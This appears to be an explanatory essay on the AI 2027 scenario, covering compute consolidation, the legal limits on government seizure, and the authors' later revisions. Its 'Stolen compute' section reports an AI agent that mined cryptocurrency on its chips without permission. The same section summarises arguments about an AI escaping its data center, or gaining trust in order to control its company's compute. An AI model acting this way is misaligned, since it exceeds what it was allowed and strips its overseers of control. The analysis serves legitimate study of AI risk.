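Dean thought this already limited OpenAI in 2024. Dean estimated that the company rented about 250,000 H100s on average, but that its largest run probably used no more than 100,000 because the connections between its data centers weren't good enough. Dean expected better methods to let the biggest runs use two or three data centers.

In the scenario, OpenBrain links its own campuses with billions of dollars' worth of fiber-optic cable, so that they work almost as if they were next door to each other. It would have to build similar links to its competitors' sites. Even SpaceX had trouble training across sites it already owned.

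Different kinds of chips cause further problems. Google uses its own TPUs, so OpenBrain would have to adapt software it wrote for Nvidia's chips. In the scenario, DeepCent has a harder version of this problem because it uses a mixture of weaker chips that are difficult to connect. It fixes most of the software problems within about a month, with help from a model it stole from OpenBrain. That is fast, but plausible if AI can already do most programming.

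OpenBrain would probably have to leave the chips where they are, because 30 percent of the 100 million H100-equivalents in Dean's forecast would need at least 16 gigawatts of power, while OpenBrain's own chips use about 10. Taking over the chips would mean also taking over the buildings, the electricity contracts and the people who run them. In the story, many of the competitors' staff join OpenBrain. If they quit instead, as many xAI researchers did, OpenBrain would get less out of the hardware.

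A willing owner can hand over compute within a month, as SpaceX did for Anthropic, but one who resists could take much longer to move customers' data, share technical knowledge or even allow access to the buildings.

### What the law allows

In *AI 2027*, the heads of the five companies don't sue, and they accept token payments in return for a role in the merged project. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that without their cooperation, the transfer would be "a huge political and legal nightmare."

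Compensation alone could be a serious obstacle, because the US Constitution requires the government to pay a fair price for property it takes. Dean estimates that an H100-equivalent will cost $15,000 in 2027. At that price, 30 million of them would cost $450 billion, more than three times the $140 billion that Dean expected the leading company to earn that year.

American presidents have more power to direct the use of compute than to confiscate it. The Defense Production Act lets the government require companies to fill defense orders before others, and lets it allocate scarce materials, services and facilities. The original act also let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that part to expire in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress.

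It would therefore be easier for a president to order cloud companies to serve OpenBrain first than to transfer their chips to it. OpenBrain would benefit nearly as much while the order lasted, but it would rent the chips instead of buying them, and their owners would get them back afterward.

Some other countries have broader powers. China's National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 allows the state to requisition civilian property for defense, with compensation. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 allows ministers to requisition property through emergency regulations. Neither law is specifically about computers.

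ExoBrain's *weekly AI news* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a deadline to accept unrestricted military use of its Claude models, and threatened consequences that included compulsion under the Defense Production Act. The dispute was about how the military could use a model, so it is only a partial precedent for transferring chips. But it suggests that a government may try to control what a company does with its AI before it tries to take the company's hardware.

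That would fit the expectations of Scott Alexander, who also co-wrote the scenario. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, he compares the future position of AI companies to that of uranium miners, rather than predicting full nationalization.

### Stolen compute

People have long worried that an AI could steal hardware for itself, and the idea came up in the 2014 discussion of *Superintelligence*.

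In 2018 the security company Proofpoint described Smominru, a network of more than 526,000 Windows computers that criminals had hijacked to mine cryptocurrency. If each computer could perform 10¹² operations a second, which is probably generous, the network had the peak speed of about 530 H100s. That is less than 0.04% of the capacity Epoch AI estimated for Colossus 2 in November 2026.

Even volunteered computers add up to little by current standards. In 2020, volunteers lent Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins, enough machines to reach about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. That is roughly the peak speed of 2,400 H100s, although the two figures don't measure exactly the same kind of operation. The simulations suited this arrangement because each machine could work alone for hours, but training a leading language model on such a network would be far harder.

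Researchers at Alibaba reported in *Let It Flow* (2025) that an AI agent they were training had used some of its assigned chips to mine cryptocurrency without being asked or permitted to. The agent already had access to those chips, so it didn't gain any compute.

*AI 2027* suggests that theft would not be the main way an AI with unintended goals got compute. It argues that an AI that escaped from its data center would probably risk more by being discovered than it would gain by escaping. It says this view could be wrong, partly because escaped copies could act faster without waiting for human approval.

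In the scenario's other ending, the AI stays where it is, earns people's trust, and by mid-2028 has almost complete control of OpenBrain's compute. Dean forecasts that the leading company will have about 15 million H100-equivalents in late 2027, nearly 30,000 times as much compute as Smominru had. An AI that persuades its owners to trust it can therefore gain far more compute than one that breaks into ordinary computers.

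### What the authors have revised

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. Compute had grown roughly as predicted, with the possible exception of the largest training runs. The group doubted that any leading company had completed a run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, though it was very uncertain.

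Actual revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario and has since grown even faster. The leading company in AI 2027 reaches $55 billion in annualized revenue in 2026, while Anthropic had reached $65 billion by the summer. Reinvestment could therefore supply more of the growth in compute than AI 2027 projected, which would make a seizure less necessary.

The top American companies were also found to be only zero to two months apart, instead of the three to nine months in AI 2027. This makes the transfer less plausible. In the scenario, OpenBrain is so far ahead of its American competitors that the government has an obvious company to support. If two or three companies were nearly level, the government would have to pick one, and the others would have a stronger reason to fight the decision in court.

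Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. To reach 50%, a merged project would also have needed chips from companies such as Google and Meta.

The group's expected dates moved later during 2025, then earlier the next year. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's contribution to the pace of progress was five months ahead of the scenario.

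*AI 2027* does not recommend its slowdown ending and disagrees with many of the decisions in it. The AI Futures Project set out what it would prefer in a later scenario, *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, ten years after it would otherwise have arrived.
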